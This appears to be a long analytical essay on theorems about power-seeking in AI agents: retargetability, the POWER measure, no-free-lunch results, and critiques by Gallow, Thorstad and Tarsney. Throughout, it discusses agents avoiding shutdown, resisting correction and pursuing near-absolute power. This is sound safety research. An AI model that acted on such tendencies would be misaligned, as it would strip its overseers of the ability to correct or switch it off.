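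If a match can be up to r times less likely than its original, the guaranteed odds fall from n:1 to n/r:1. Suppose n is 500 and a designer is a thousand times as likely to write a given evaluator that favours shutdown as any one of its matches. The guaranteed odds are then only 1:2, so her evaluator could favour shutdown two times in three. No finite n can outweigh every possible bias, not even the 10¹⁸² in one of Turner's toy examples, because r has no upper limit. If she would never write the matches, r is infinite.

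Turner and Tadepalli also let the parameter be a probability distribution over utility functions, which suits a designer who has not decided on a single utility function. This does not settle whether A or B is more likely under her distribution, because that distribution is itself only one member of an orbit. The exception is a distribution that no permutation changes. Its orbit has a single member, and if that member made A more likely than B, the inequality would require 0 to be at least n, which is impossible. So a maximiser whose utility function is drawn from such a distribution is at least as likely to end up in B as in A.

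### Evaluators that people design

Turner himself raised the obvious objection that real evaluators are simple and people design them for a purpose. Programmers give Pac-Man points for eating dots, a football program points for touchdowns, and a robot hand points for solving a Rubik's cube. Almost every permutation of such a reward function assigns high and low scores to situations without following any rule.

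Simple evaluators are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. A million outcomes with different scores can be ranked in 1,000,000! ways, and specifying one ranking takes about 18.5 million bits. A program of 1,000 characters contains only 8,000 bits, so programs that short can produce at most one in every 2^(18,000,000) rankings.

Turner replies that the more ways designers can get an evaluator wrong, the more likely it is a priori that they did. He concludes that designers must either really know what they are doing or use methods that are somehow hard to get wrong.

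Suppose a designer aims for an evaluator that favours a harmless set A, but with probability ε she mistakenly produces a random member of the orbit. If there are no ties, her evaluator favours B with probability at least ε × n/(n + 1). This lower bound depends much more on ε than on n. For ε = 5 percent, it is 3.3 percent when n is 2 and 4.99 percent when n is 500, and it never exceeds 5 percent.

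Real mistakes aren't random permutations. Suppose a programmer intends the utilities (0, 10, 5) for death, apple and cherry, but gets the sign wrong, which is a common mistake. Pac-Man receives (0, −10, −5), so the best outcome changes from apple, in B, to death, in A. Turner's argument gives a good reason to worry about evaluators that have to be exactly right, but to get a probability from it we would have to study which mistakes designers make.

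### Only certain exchanges have to be allowed

Most permuted evaluators are absurd, but that alone is no reason to dismiss the theorem, because n-retargetability does not require the set of evaluators Θ to include them all. Simple retargetability assumes that Θ is closed under permutation. Under n-retargetability, for each evaluator in Θ that favours A, only its n chosen permuted versions must also be in Θ.

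For example, let Θ contain only (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). Three of the six arrangements are missing, so Θ isn't closed under permutation. But death has the highest value only in (10, 5, 0), and both swaps that move the highest value to another outcome produce members of Θ. A maximiser is therefore 2-retargetable over this set.

Suppose we add (10, 0, 5), which also favours death. No single permutation turns both this arrangement and (10, 5, 0) into members of Θ that favour a fruit, so the maximiser is no longer retargetable at all, although the split is still even. We can always remove evaluators that favour A without harming retargetability, but if we add one, Θ also needs its permuted versions to stay retargetable.

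If A contains a single outcome, the required permutations can be swaps, which exchange two scores and leave the rest unchanged. The resulting evaluator is much less strange than a random one. For example, it might reward a robot for how far east it travels, except that the scores for being switched off and for standing in one particular spot are exchanged.

Still, such an evaluator is more complicated than the original. Suppose the chance that a designer writes an evaluator halves with each extra bit of code. Specifying which of n outcomes swaps scores with shutdown takes about log₂ n bits, so each swapped version is about n times less likely than the original. All n versions together are then about as likely as the original, and the code for the exception makes them less likely still. This weighting cancels the factor n in the guarantee, but it doesn't rule out a tendency towards B, since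 many simple evaluators may favour B without being swapped versions of anything.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

Whether a set of evaluators is closed also depends on what they score. Suppose Pac-Man's player has two buttons. The first press leads to death or survival, depending on the button. The player then presses buttons ten more times, although these presses do nothing after death. Either way, there are 1,024 possible sequences of these ten presses.

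Death and survival each have 1,024 complete records of screens and buttons. If an evaluator can assign any score to any complete record, we can exchange the death records with the survival records one for one, so exactly as many evaluators favour death as favour survival, apart from ties. If the evaluator scores only the screens, every sequence after death gives the same record, while survival may offer up to 1,024 different records, so the advantage of survival can be 1,024 to 1.

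Turner concluded that the tendency is strong for utility functions that score only observations, moderate for rewards that depend on the current state, and absent when utility functions can score actions as well as observations. The evaluators that ignore buttons are a subset of those that may score buttons, but this subset is not closed under exchanges of complete records. Most such exchanges would turn an evaluator that ignores buttons into one that responds to them. So restricting the evaluators can create a tendency as well as destroy one.

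Practical reward functions are usually weighted sums of a few measured features, such as points, speed or items collected. The natural permutations then swap the weights, as with the four items in Montezuma's Revenge, rather than the scores of individual screens.

Turner gives an example in which limiting what the reward can depend on strengthens the tendency to favor the side with more options. An agent on a small grid can go left, where there are two final states, or right, where there are three. If every state can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that going right is at least as good as going left for at least half the ways of arranging the rewards among the states, because the three states on the right contain only one non-overlapping copy of the two on the left. If the reward instead depends only on the shape in the agent's square, the agent can reach a triangle on the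 left and a circle or a star on the right, so going right is at least as good for two-thirds of the ways of arranging the three weights among the shapes.

The argument works because swapping features corresponds to swapping states. Swapping the triangle's square with the circle's and then reading off the shapes gives the same result as reading off the shapes and then swapping the words "triangle" and "circle". Turner shows that if the tendency holds for states, this kind of agreement is enough for it to hold for features too.

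In another of his grids, the features are the agent's coordinates x and y. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If both weights are −1, the agent prefers the left, and exchanging the weights changes nothing because they are equal. So there is no orbit-level tendency to go right. Turning the left-hand states into the right-hand ones requires reversing the signs of the coordinates, which no exchange of weights can do. If we allowed sign changes too, every set of weights that favoured the left would have a partner that favoured the right, and the counts for left and right would be equal.

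The choice of features can also hide most of the options in B. If the only features are "dead" and "alive", the designer has only two weights to swap, so the count for survival is one to one, even if it would be a thousand to one with a separate score for every state.

Sometimes the signs of the weights matter more than their arrangement. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed opponent and receives a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. He predicts the following results, without having run the training:

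- If all the weights are zero, there is nothing to learn, and the agent soon loses.
- If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and doesn't care whether it loses.
- If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, for which it has to survive.

Designers who want an agent to collect something will almost always use a positive weight. Turner predicts survival in every such case, so there is no need to count permutations. The prediction for negative weights depends on the game. One reader objected that an agent with a large initial stock might have to build infrastructure to spend it, or cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner agreed that other games could create such incentives. In 2023, he added a warning that this analysis treats a reward function as the agent's goal, which he had come to see as a mistake.

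Neural reward models are harder to fit into the theorem. They have far more adjustable numbers than a sum of four features, but the number of evaluators they can express doesn't grow with the number of outcomes. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion settings. An evaluator that approves exactly half of N outcomes has an orbit of nearly 2ᴺ members, so the network cannot express all of them once N is somewhat above 112 billion. If the outcomes are texts, N passes that point at a length of three tokens (the units in which language models read and write), because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such texts.

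So a fixed-size reward model cannot express even one complete orbit of this kind. Retargetability might still hold, because it requires only certain exchanges, and a large network can probably store an exception for a few outcomes. But a reward model learns from examples and tends to give similar texts similar scores, so relabelling its training examples to reward one text would also change the scores of many related texts. Permuting the network's weights doesn't help either, because exchanging two weights doesn't generally exchange the scores of two outcomes.

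### No free lunch

Researchers studying search algorithms encountered the question of closure under permutation much earlier. In 1997, Wolpert and Macready published a "no free lunch" theorem about algorithms that try candidates one at a time, never repeat a candidate, and receive no information except the candidates' scores. All such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible evaluators on a finite set of candidates. This holds for any performance measure that depends only on the sequence of scores received.

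Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that when all evaluators in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance on the set if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives the average number of tries needed to find a solution in that case. With N candidates, of which s are solutions, it is (N + 1)/(s + 1) for every algorithm. If one of four candidates is the solution and each is equally likely, this is 2.5 tries. For one solution among a million candidates, it is about 500,000 tries, whether we use an evolutionary algorithm or go through the candidates in alphabetical order.

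Closure matters even with four candidates. If we remove the evaluator that makes the fourth candidate the solution, an algorithm that tries the first three in order needs 2 tries on average, while one that starts with the fourth needs 3. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) studies when the no-free-lunch average stops reflecting benchmark results. It compares algorithms that differ only in the order in which they try candidates, using evaluators with two possible values so that it can test small cases exhaustively.

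*On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (Igel and Toussaint, 2001) proves that closed sets are extremely rare. With four candidates and two possible scores, there are 16 evaluators, which form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of these are closed. With ten candidates, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ sets are closed.

Igel and Toussaint's argument from neighbourhoods is more convincing than rarity alone, because nobody chooses a set of evaluators at random. In most practical problems, some candidates are similar to each other, and the evaluators reflect this in some way. For example, the best candidate may never be right next to the worst. A set of evaluators with that restriction cannot be closed under permutation, because some permutation would put the two side by side. A limit on the number of local optima also prevents closure if it is lower than the largest number that permutations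 could produce.

Igel and Toussaint also considered the case where some evaluators are more likely than others. They found that all algorithms then have equal average performance exactly when evaluators in the same orbit are equally likely. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such a distribution block-uniform. We could also read the orbit count directly as a probability under this same condition.

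Together, though not separately, the two sets of theorems suggest that real search works because its evaluators have structure that most permutations destroy. If every evaluator in an orbit were equally likely, a high score for one outcome would give no hint about which untried outcome might score higher. A selection loop could still avoid policies known to lead to outcomes it had already tried, but it could not use its successes to find better outcomes.

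In a row of a thousand policies, where a small change turns each policy into one of its neighbours, a loop that accepts only improvements will always find the best policy if scores rise steadily to a single peak and then fall. Of all the ways to arrange a thousand different scores, 2⁹⁹⁹ have this shape, or about one in 10²²⁶⁷. In a typical arrangement, about a third of the policies score higher than both their neighbours, and the loop stops at one of them after a few steps. Whether it ends in A or B then depends mostly on where it started.

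So if a loop relies on gradual improvement, it barely works in almost all the cases that a count over full orbits includes. Requiring only that the swaps in the proof leave the distribution unchanged doesn't solve this problem. If A is a single outcome and we swap it with every other outcome in turn, combinations of these swaps produce all permutations, so the distribution is block-uniform again. The weaker condition, that the matches of an evaluator favouring A are at least as likely as the evaluator itself, allows distributions under which search works, but we then have to argue for that condition directly.

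Exchanging feature weights is a good reply to this objection because it usually preserves the reward's structure. The robot's rewards for running east and for running north both rise gradually as it moves in the right direction, so training that works for one will probably work for the other. Exchanging the weights on iron and coal in a mining game likewise leaves the reward a simple sum of quantities.

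With four weights the factor is smaller, because they have at most 24 arrangements. If even one arrangement favours A, at most 23 can favour B. Factors like 10¹⁸² come from counting evaluators that give a separate score to every outcome or history, and most of those are useless for search. Even with four weights, the count is a probability only if the designer is equally likely to attach a given weight to any of the features.

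### When "most" does not chain together

Even if most evaluators favour gathering resources over staying idle, and most favour staying idle over shutting down, it doesn't follow that most favour gathering resources over shutting down. A commenter on Turner and Tadepalli's work showed this with a matrix whose rows are (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1). Each column adds up to 6, so if we divide by 6 we can read the entries as the probabilities with which a procedure picks each outcome.

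| Outcome | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Apple | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Cherry | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The three parameters form a single orbit. Death is more probable than the apple under parameters 2 and 3, the apple is more probable than the cherry under 1 and 3, and the cherry is more probable than death under 1 and 2. So each outcome has a two-to-one advantage over the next, in a cycle. Condorcet's voting paradox has the same form, with three voters in place of the three parameters.

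The procedure is also 2-retargetable in each of these comparisons. For example, the apple beats death only under parameter 1, and swapping 1 with 2 or with 3 gives the two parameters under which death beats the apple. Swapping two outcomes and the two corresponding parameters changes this procedure's probabilities, whereas it would not change those of a procedure that depends only on expected utilities.

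Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited rule for chaining comparisons, in which just one comparison may hold for most parameters and the others must always hold. If X is always at least as probable as Y, most parameters favour Y over Z, and Z is always at least as probable as W, then most parameters favour X over W.

Chains with more than one such link can still be informative when the factors are large. Suppose X has an advantage over Y by a factor of 500, and Y has the same advantage over Z. Each comparison is strictly reversed under at most one parameter in 501, so X is at least as probable as Z under at least 499 in 501. With factors of 2, the same reasoning guarantees this for only one parameter in three, and the Pac-Man table shows that the guarantee can't be improved.

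The commenter proposes fixing this by adding up each outcome's probabilities over an orbit, instead of counting how often one outcome's probability is larger than another's. In the table, every outcome's probabilities add up to 1, so the circle becomes a three-way tie. Circles cannot occur within an orbit under this method, because the sums are ordinary numbers.

Sums also reflect how strongly a procedure favours each set. Suppose that under two of three parameters a loop picks B with probability .51 and A with probability .49, and under the third it always picks A. The count favours B by two to one, but if we choose a parameter at random, the loop ends in A 66 percent of the time. If B is dangerous, the sum is the more useful measure.

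Retargetability then has to be stronger as well. Whenever the procedure favours A by some margin, the permuted parameter must make it favour B by at least the same margin. A permutation maps different parameters to different parameters, so each margin in favour of A is matched by a separate margin, at least as large, in favour of B. The total for B is therefore at least the total for A. The loop in the last example does not meet this condition, because it favours A by a margin of 1 under the third parameter and never favours B by more than .02.

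*Natural Abstraction* (2023), by the same commenter, applies sums over orbits to a different problem: which information various agents would prefer to keep if they can't keep everything. Hardly any preferences are common to all utility functions, because one summary of the facts is at least as good as another for every utility function only if we could reconstruct the second from the first, possibly with added noise. *Natural Abstraction* therefore needs to aggregate over utility functions. Comparing sums in every orbit identifies the preferences that hold under every distribution over utility functions that is unchanged by the permutations.

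The commenter also replaced the full set of permutations with smaller groups. A group of permutations contains the reverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. A smaller group gives smaller orbits, and only the permutations in the group have to leave the distribution over evaluators unchanged.

Pac-Man's utilities show how much this can help. If we only rotate the utilities, (10, 5, 0) becomes (0, 10, 5) and then (5, 0, 10). Death is best in one of these three arrangements and a fruit is best in the other two, so we still get a factor of 2. If a designer chooses among just these three with equal probability, a search algorithm that knows this can work out all three utilities from one score. If it tries death first and finds a utility of 10, death is the best outcome. If the utility is 0, the apple is best, and if it is 5, the cherry is best. The algorithm needs 5/3 tries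 on average to reach the best outcome, whereas any algorithm needs 2 when all six arrangements are equally likely.

B can therefore have an advantage even among evaluators that a search algorithm can exploit, if we choose the right group of permutations. For real loops, the difficulty is finding permutations that preserve the structure the search relies on and also turn outcomes in A into outcomes in B. Rotating a robot's room by 90 degrees maps east to north and keeps neighbouring positions next to each other, so training should work just as well afterwards. But the rotation maps a switched-off robot to another switched-off robot, so it cannot redirect the loop from shutdown to anything else.

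## When the larger set of outcomes requires power

The retargetability theorem does not depend on what the outcomes are, so the tendency it describes need not be power-seeking. Suppose Pac-Man could choose with certainty among five ways to die and two ways to survive. If seven different utilities were assigned to these outcomes, a utility maximiser would choose to die under five-sevenths of the possible assignments.

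A tendency towards B counts as power-seeking only in environments where reaching the outcomes in B requires the agent to pass through states that give it more power than it would have on the way to A. To check this, we need a measure of power.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions R. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by γ for every step it has to wait. The optimal value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects from state s onwards. The power of s is then

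POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. If Pac-Man goes left, he stays dead forever and receives the same reward r at every step. After the first r, his discounted rewards add up to γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, which is 1/2 on average. If he goes right, he enters a corridor from which he can move to the apple or the cherry and stay there. The same calculation gives the larger of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. Going right leads to more POWER than going left, so it counts as power-seeking.

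With k fruits instead of two, the corridor's POWER is k/(k + 1). If all the utilities are different, a maximiser survives in the same share of arrangements. This fits a claim in Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the power at stake.

However, a state can have more POWER than another without an orbit-level tendency to go there. In the earlier example, Pac-Man could choose only between a 30 percent chance of the apple with a 70 percent chance of the cherry, and the reverse. The corridor then has a POWER of about .57, compared with .5 for death, but death was the best choice in four of the six arrangements of the utilities 10, 9 and 0.

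POWER also depends on the distribution D. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 for death and 0 for everything else, death has a POWER of 1 and the corridor has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore compare POWER across permuted versions of D. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many versions of D give the first state more POWER as give it less.

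A far-sighted agent's POWER hardly changes when it takes a step it can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For γ = .99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most .01. Big losses of power come from steps that are hard to reverse, which is why this literature discusses shutdown so much.

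### Actions, outcomes and features

Keeping its options open helps a policy in a selection loop only if the evaluator scores what those options lead to. In the earlier Montezuma's Revenge example from Turner and Tadepalli, every first move except "down" is fatal. Suppose all deaths end on the same black screen, and a surviving player can finish on any of six screens, three blue and three green. The table shows how often a maximiser survives if we arrange different scores in every possible way.

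| What the evaluator scores | Number of separate scores | Share of arrangements that favour survival |
|---|---|---|
| The first move | 5 | 1/5 |
| The final screen | 7 | 6/7 |
| The colour of the final screen | 3 | 2/3 |

All three rows have the same environment, and going down preserves the player's options in each. But most arrangements favour going down only in the last two rows. The tendency is weaker for colours than for screens, because the evaluator can't distinguish screens of the same colour.

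A loop belongs in the first row if its evaluator grades each step without giving credit for what the step makes possible. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice. Most people who build an agent want it to bring about some outcome. The length of the scored episode limits which outcomes count, because an evaluation at step 1,000 can't favour a policy for what would happen at step 2,000.

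### A sorting program and an online shop

Suppose a loop evolves programs for sorting lists. The evaluator runs each program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a fixed amount of memory and one processor, rejects any program that puts a list in the wrong order, and scores the others by speed. We can easily retarget this loop. If we time the programs on short lists instead of long ones, a different program will probably win.

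The loop might also favour a larger set over a smaller one. Suppose that programs that split the list into parts can achieve twenty different running times, and programs that don't can achieve five others. If the loop reliably finds the running time with the highest score, it will choose a program that splits the list under four-fifths of the arrangements of scores. That is an orbit-level tendency, but no running time in either set requires the program to keep running afterwards or to acquire anything. If we treat the choice of a program as an action, each program leads to a final state with a recorded time, and under the uniform distribution all these states have a POWER of 1/2.

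If the sandbox let a program run faster by shutting down other programs on the same machine, some running times would be available only to programs that took resources from others. The evaluator would then reward taking resources, even though it still measured only speed.

Now suppose the candidates are policies for an agent that runs an online shop for a month, and the evaluator scores the state of the shop on the last day. If the owner switches the agent off on day two, it has little influence over the final state. If it is still running, with money in the account and access to suppliers, it can bring about thousands of final states with different stock, prices and customers. Most ways of arranging scores among these states favour policies that keep the agent running and solvent.

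Even in this open environment, the advantage disappears if the evaluator checks only whether one parcel went out on day one. A policy that sends the parcel and lets the owner switch the agent off on day two then scores as well as any other.

### Power that is useful but not worth the cost

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that having power would be useful for most goals from the claim that agents with most goals would be rational to pursue it. Arguments about power-seeking often conflate the two. Gallow writes that a billion dollars might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would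 delay the milk.

POWER bears on the first claim, that power is useful. It measures how well an agent could do once it is in a state, and leaves out what the agent gives up to get there. The retargetability theorem is about what a procedure picks, so if a selection loop meets the theorem's condition, we don't need a further argument that power will be pursued because it is useful. The sacrifices Gallow describes matter to whether the loop meets that condition.

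For example, suppose an agent can reach one outcome directly and two others only by a detour to gather resources. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a maximiser takes the detour in four of them. If the evaluator deducts 6 points for the delay, the maximiser takes the detour only in the two cases where the direct outcome is worth 0. It takes the direct route in the other four, even though the detour still leads to more outcomes.

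This objection applies to selection loops as well as to optimal agents. A loop doesn't account for a detour's drawbacks in advance, but policies that take the detour score lower, though only if the evaluator measures those drawbacks. A milk-delivery loop that checked only whether the milk arrived would not select against a detour, however long the customer had to wait.

Some defenders of the risk argument have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would lose little by acquiring power. He replies that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so the suggestion assumes something about its desires. We are often in a better position with a selection loop, because we can check what the evaluator penalises.

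Gallow also mentions drawbacks of having more options, such as the effort of choosing among them and the resentment of people who have fewer. Choosing takes no extra effort for a finished policy that looks up its next move in a table, but resentment could still matter if it led people to interfere with the policy and lower its score.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. A bias in his sense means only that the agent picks an act from n options with probability greater than 1/n, so the effect can be small. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, two others are each a coin toss between two outcomes unique to that act,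 and we draw all the utilities independently from the same normal distribution. The certain act is then best about 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without a bias.

The third bias resembles the result Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. The sorting loop and the shop suggest he is right to distinguish the two. A bias towards having more choices later leads to seeking money only in an environment where money provides those choices.

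### How much power the argument needs

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even the claim about pursuit is too weak for the usual argument about catastrophic risk. That argument depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over the human race.

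According to Thorstad, the theorems of Turner and colleagues mainly support the claim that agents tend to avoid being shut down. Shutdown avoidance enters the risk argument later, as a reply to the objection that we could switch off an AI that tried to take over, and it doesn't show that the AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An agent can also seek power in their sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

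None of this depends on the agent being optimal, so it applies to selection loops too. The shop example gives us reason to expect policies that keep the agent running and solvent, but no reason to expect policies that take over the banking system.

A defender could instead define B as the outcomes that an agent could bring about after disempowering humanity, and A as all the others. If B contained several copies of A, and the loop met the theorem's condition, most permuted evaluators would favour disempowerment. The logic is sound, but Turner and colleagues don't establish that the real world contains such copies. The evaluator would also have to give separate scores to outcomes that only an extremely powerful agent could produce, and an evaluator that looks at one shop for one month doesn't do this.

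One could also reply that shutdown avoidance is bad enough. Turner argues in his dissertation that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. The theorems give some support to his conclusion, at least where the evaluator distinguishes many outcomes that require survival, but they don't establish the premise that most goals conflict with ours. Still, a slightly misguided agent that its owner can't correct is a problem even if it never threatens humanity, and Thorstad's standard of catastrophe leaves that problem out.

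### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's second, more technical challenge replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the 2021 theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and there are five final states besides shutdown. Shutdown is then best in one-sixth of the ways to assign six different rewards to the six states. If 100 dream states replace shutdown, a dream state is best in about 95 percent of the ways to assign 105 different rewards.

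Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, the threat isn't durable, because we could avoid it by telling them about Dreamland. If they would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, we can't infer much from the number of states, but the original argument about shutdown relied on that kind of inference. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

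In a selection loop, the evaluator determines which states count as the same outcome, so we don't have to guess which ones an agent would regard as similar. If it gives every dream state the same score, Dreamland counts as one outcome, and the odds are the same as for ordinary shutdown. If it scores the dream states separately, the loop may well select policies that go there. Under the second answer, then, we still count outcomes, but we treat states as different outcomes only if the evaluator scores them separately.

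This also makes Dreamland less attractive as a safety measure. The shop's owner wants an evaluator that rewards a well-run shop, so all the dream states would get the same poor score and the loop would select policies that avoid them. She could prevent this only by rewarding Dreamland as well, but then the loop might select agents that stayed in Dreamland instead of running the shop.

Thorstad's challenge does succeed against any argument that infers agents' behaviour directly from the number of states in their environment. Such an argument also fails for selection loops, because a designer can add or remove states without changing anything that matters to the evaluation.

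### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permuted versions of them. He thinks the theorems are worrying only if the agent could easily have had the permuted values. To show that this isn't always the case, he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a monster, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had them. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

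The previous section's objection about how likely designers are to choose each evaluator applies as much to loops as to optimal agents. But "could easily have had" is clearer for a loop, because we can replace the evaluator and run the loop again. This shows what would have happened with the other evaluator, though not how likely anyone was to use it.

Thorstad also relies on the agent's ability to learn, arguing that a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training data would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This argument doesn't apply to every selection loop. The Pac-Man player that consists of a table of moves can't learn about morality, and neither can an evaluator that measures running time. If the generator is a language model, what it has learned about morality may make harmful plans rare. But as calculated earlier, strong enough selection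 can overcome such a bias in the generator if the evaluator favours the rare plans. Experiments are needed to find out how far trained models keep to what they have learned.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the idea that agents tend to seek power. He agrees that the existing theorems make too many assumptions to support the idea in general, but he takes Gallow and Thorstad to show that it lacks support, not that it is false.

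Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, and any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as its permuted versions. He defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from. One set can be larger than another in several senses, which lead to different predictions about which set a random agent will choose.

| How the sets compare | How often the agent chooses the larger set |
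|---|---|
| The larger set includes the smaller one | More often than not |
| The smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one | With probability 1 |
| The larger set includes a relabelled copy of the smaller one | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy of the smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one | More often than not |

In the second row, the agent with the larger set can do a little better, whatever its goal. Extra money or computing power might have roughly this effect. The third row is the closest to the set copies in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

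Gallow warned that defining power as the ability to pursue your ends without any downside makes it trivially useful, just as birthday candles without any downside are useful. Tarsney admits that the first two results are elementary but denies that they are empty. If the second row applies, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome in exchange for the larger set. This is a prediction about pursuing power when doing so has a downside, which is what Gallow asked for.

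But real choices rarely fit any of the four rows. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of all such agents. His example compares two situations with four possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the other three with probability 1/6 each.

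An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So which situation is more powerful depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. POWER assigns a number to every state once we choose a distribution over reward functions, but that choice can determine which situation ranks higher.

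The ambiguity disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other situation under every utility function, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. He concludes that the results are more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than for agents with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out desirable alternatives such as a quiet life.

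A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power gives an agent its best outcome, worth 1, if it succeeds and its worst, worth 0, if it fails. The agent will make the attempt if the probability of success is greater than the utility of carrying on as before. If that utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, nine in ten agents will make the attempt when the chance of success is 90 percent, but only one in ten will when it is 10 percent.

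The argument is weaker for selection loops. A loop can select a policy that gains such power and uses it to produce the highest-scoring outcome only if the generator proposes one, and such policies may be extremely rare. The policy must also score higher than policies that gain less power. If a test suite gives full marks to any program that passes every test, a program that takes over the data centre can at best tie with one that passes the tests without doing so.

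Absolute power also depends on which outcomes are listed. A Pac-Man player that can reach every final screen has absolute power over everything its evaluator scores. In small environments like this, a loop can easily find policies that gain and use absolute power, but this has little consequence.

Tarsney leaves open the separate question of whether one agent's power comes at the expense of others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, he thinks one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of others. The owner of the online shop and her agent could both benefit from healthy sales, but they can't both have the final say over whether the agent stays on.

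## Whether trained models carry the tendency into new situations

The evaluator in a selection loop affects the policy only while the loop is running. Most concerns about power-seeking involve what the policy does afterwards, often in situations the evaluator never scored.

Suppose a loop trains a Pac-Man player on a hundred mazes without off switches, and the player is then put in a new maze that has one. Two evaluators could give the same scores in the training mazes, but one could give a 10 for walking into the switch and the other a 0. The loop would produce the same policy with either evaluator, because it never uses the scores for the new maze. If that policy walks into the switch, permuting those scores can't redirect it. The designer would have to change the scores in the training mazes, and the effect on the new maze would depend on how the policy generalises.

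When the player is a table of moves, the programmer keeps the table that did best in the hundred mazes. The table's entries for the new maze had no influence on that choice, so they are still random. If one of four equally likely moves leads into the switch, the player has a one in four chance of making that move, whichever evaluator the programmer used. A neural network, however, uses the same weights in every maze, so anything that training changes may also change what the network does in a new one.

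### What reward does to a network

In 2022, Turner argued that a well-trained reinforcement learning agent will not necessarily pursue reward, even though textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as a way of making agents maximise it. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO and most of the reinforcement learning used on language models. These algorithms use the reward to adjust the network's weights, strengthening the computations that led to the reward. Nothing in this procedure requires the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

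Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could seize the button and press it all day. But its training has strengthened collecting rubbish, and a robot that wants rubbish in the bin has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would gradually make it care about buttons instead.

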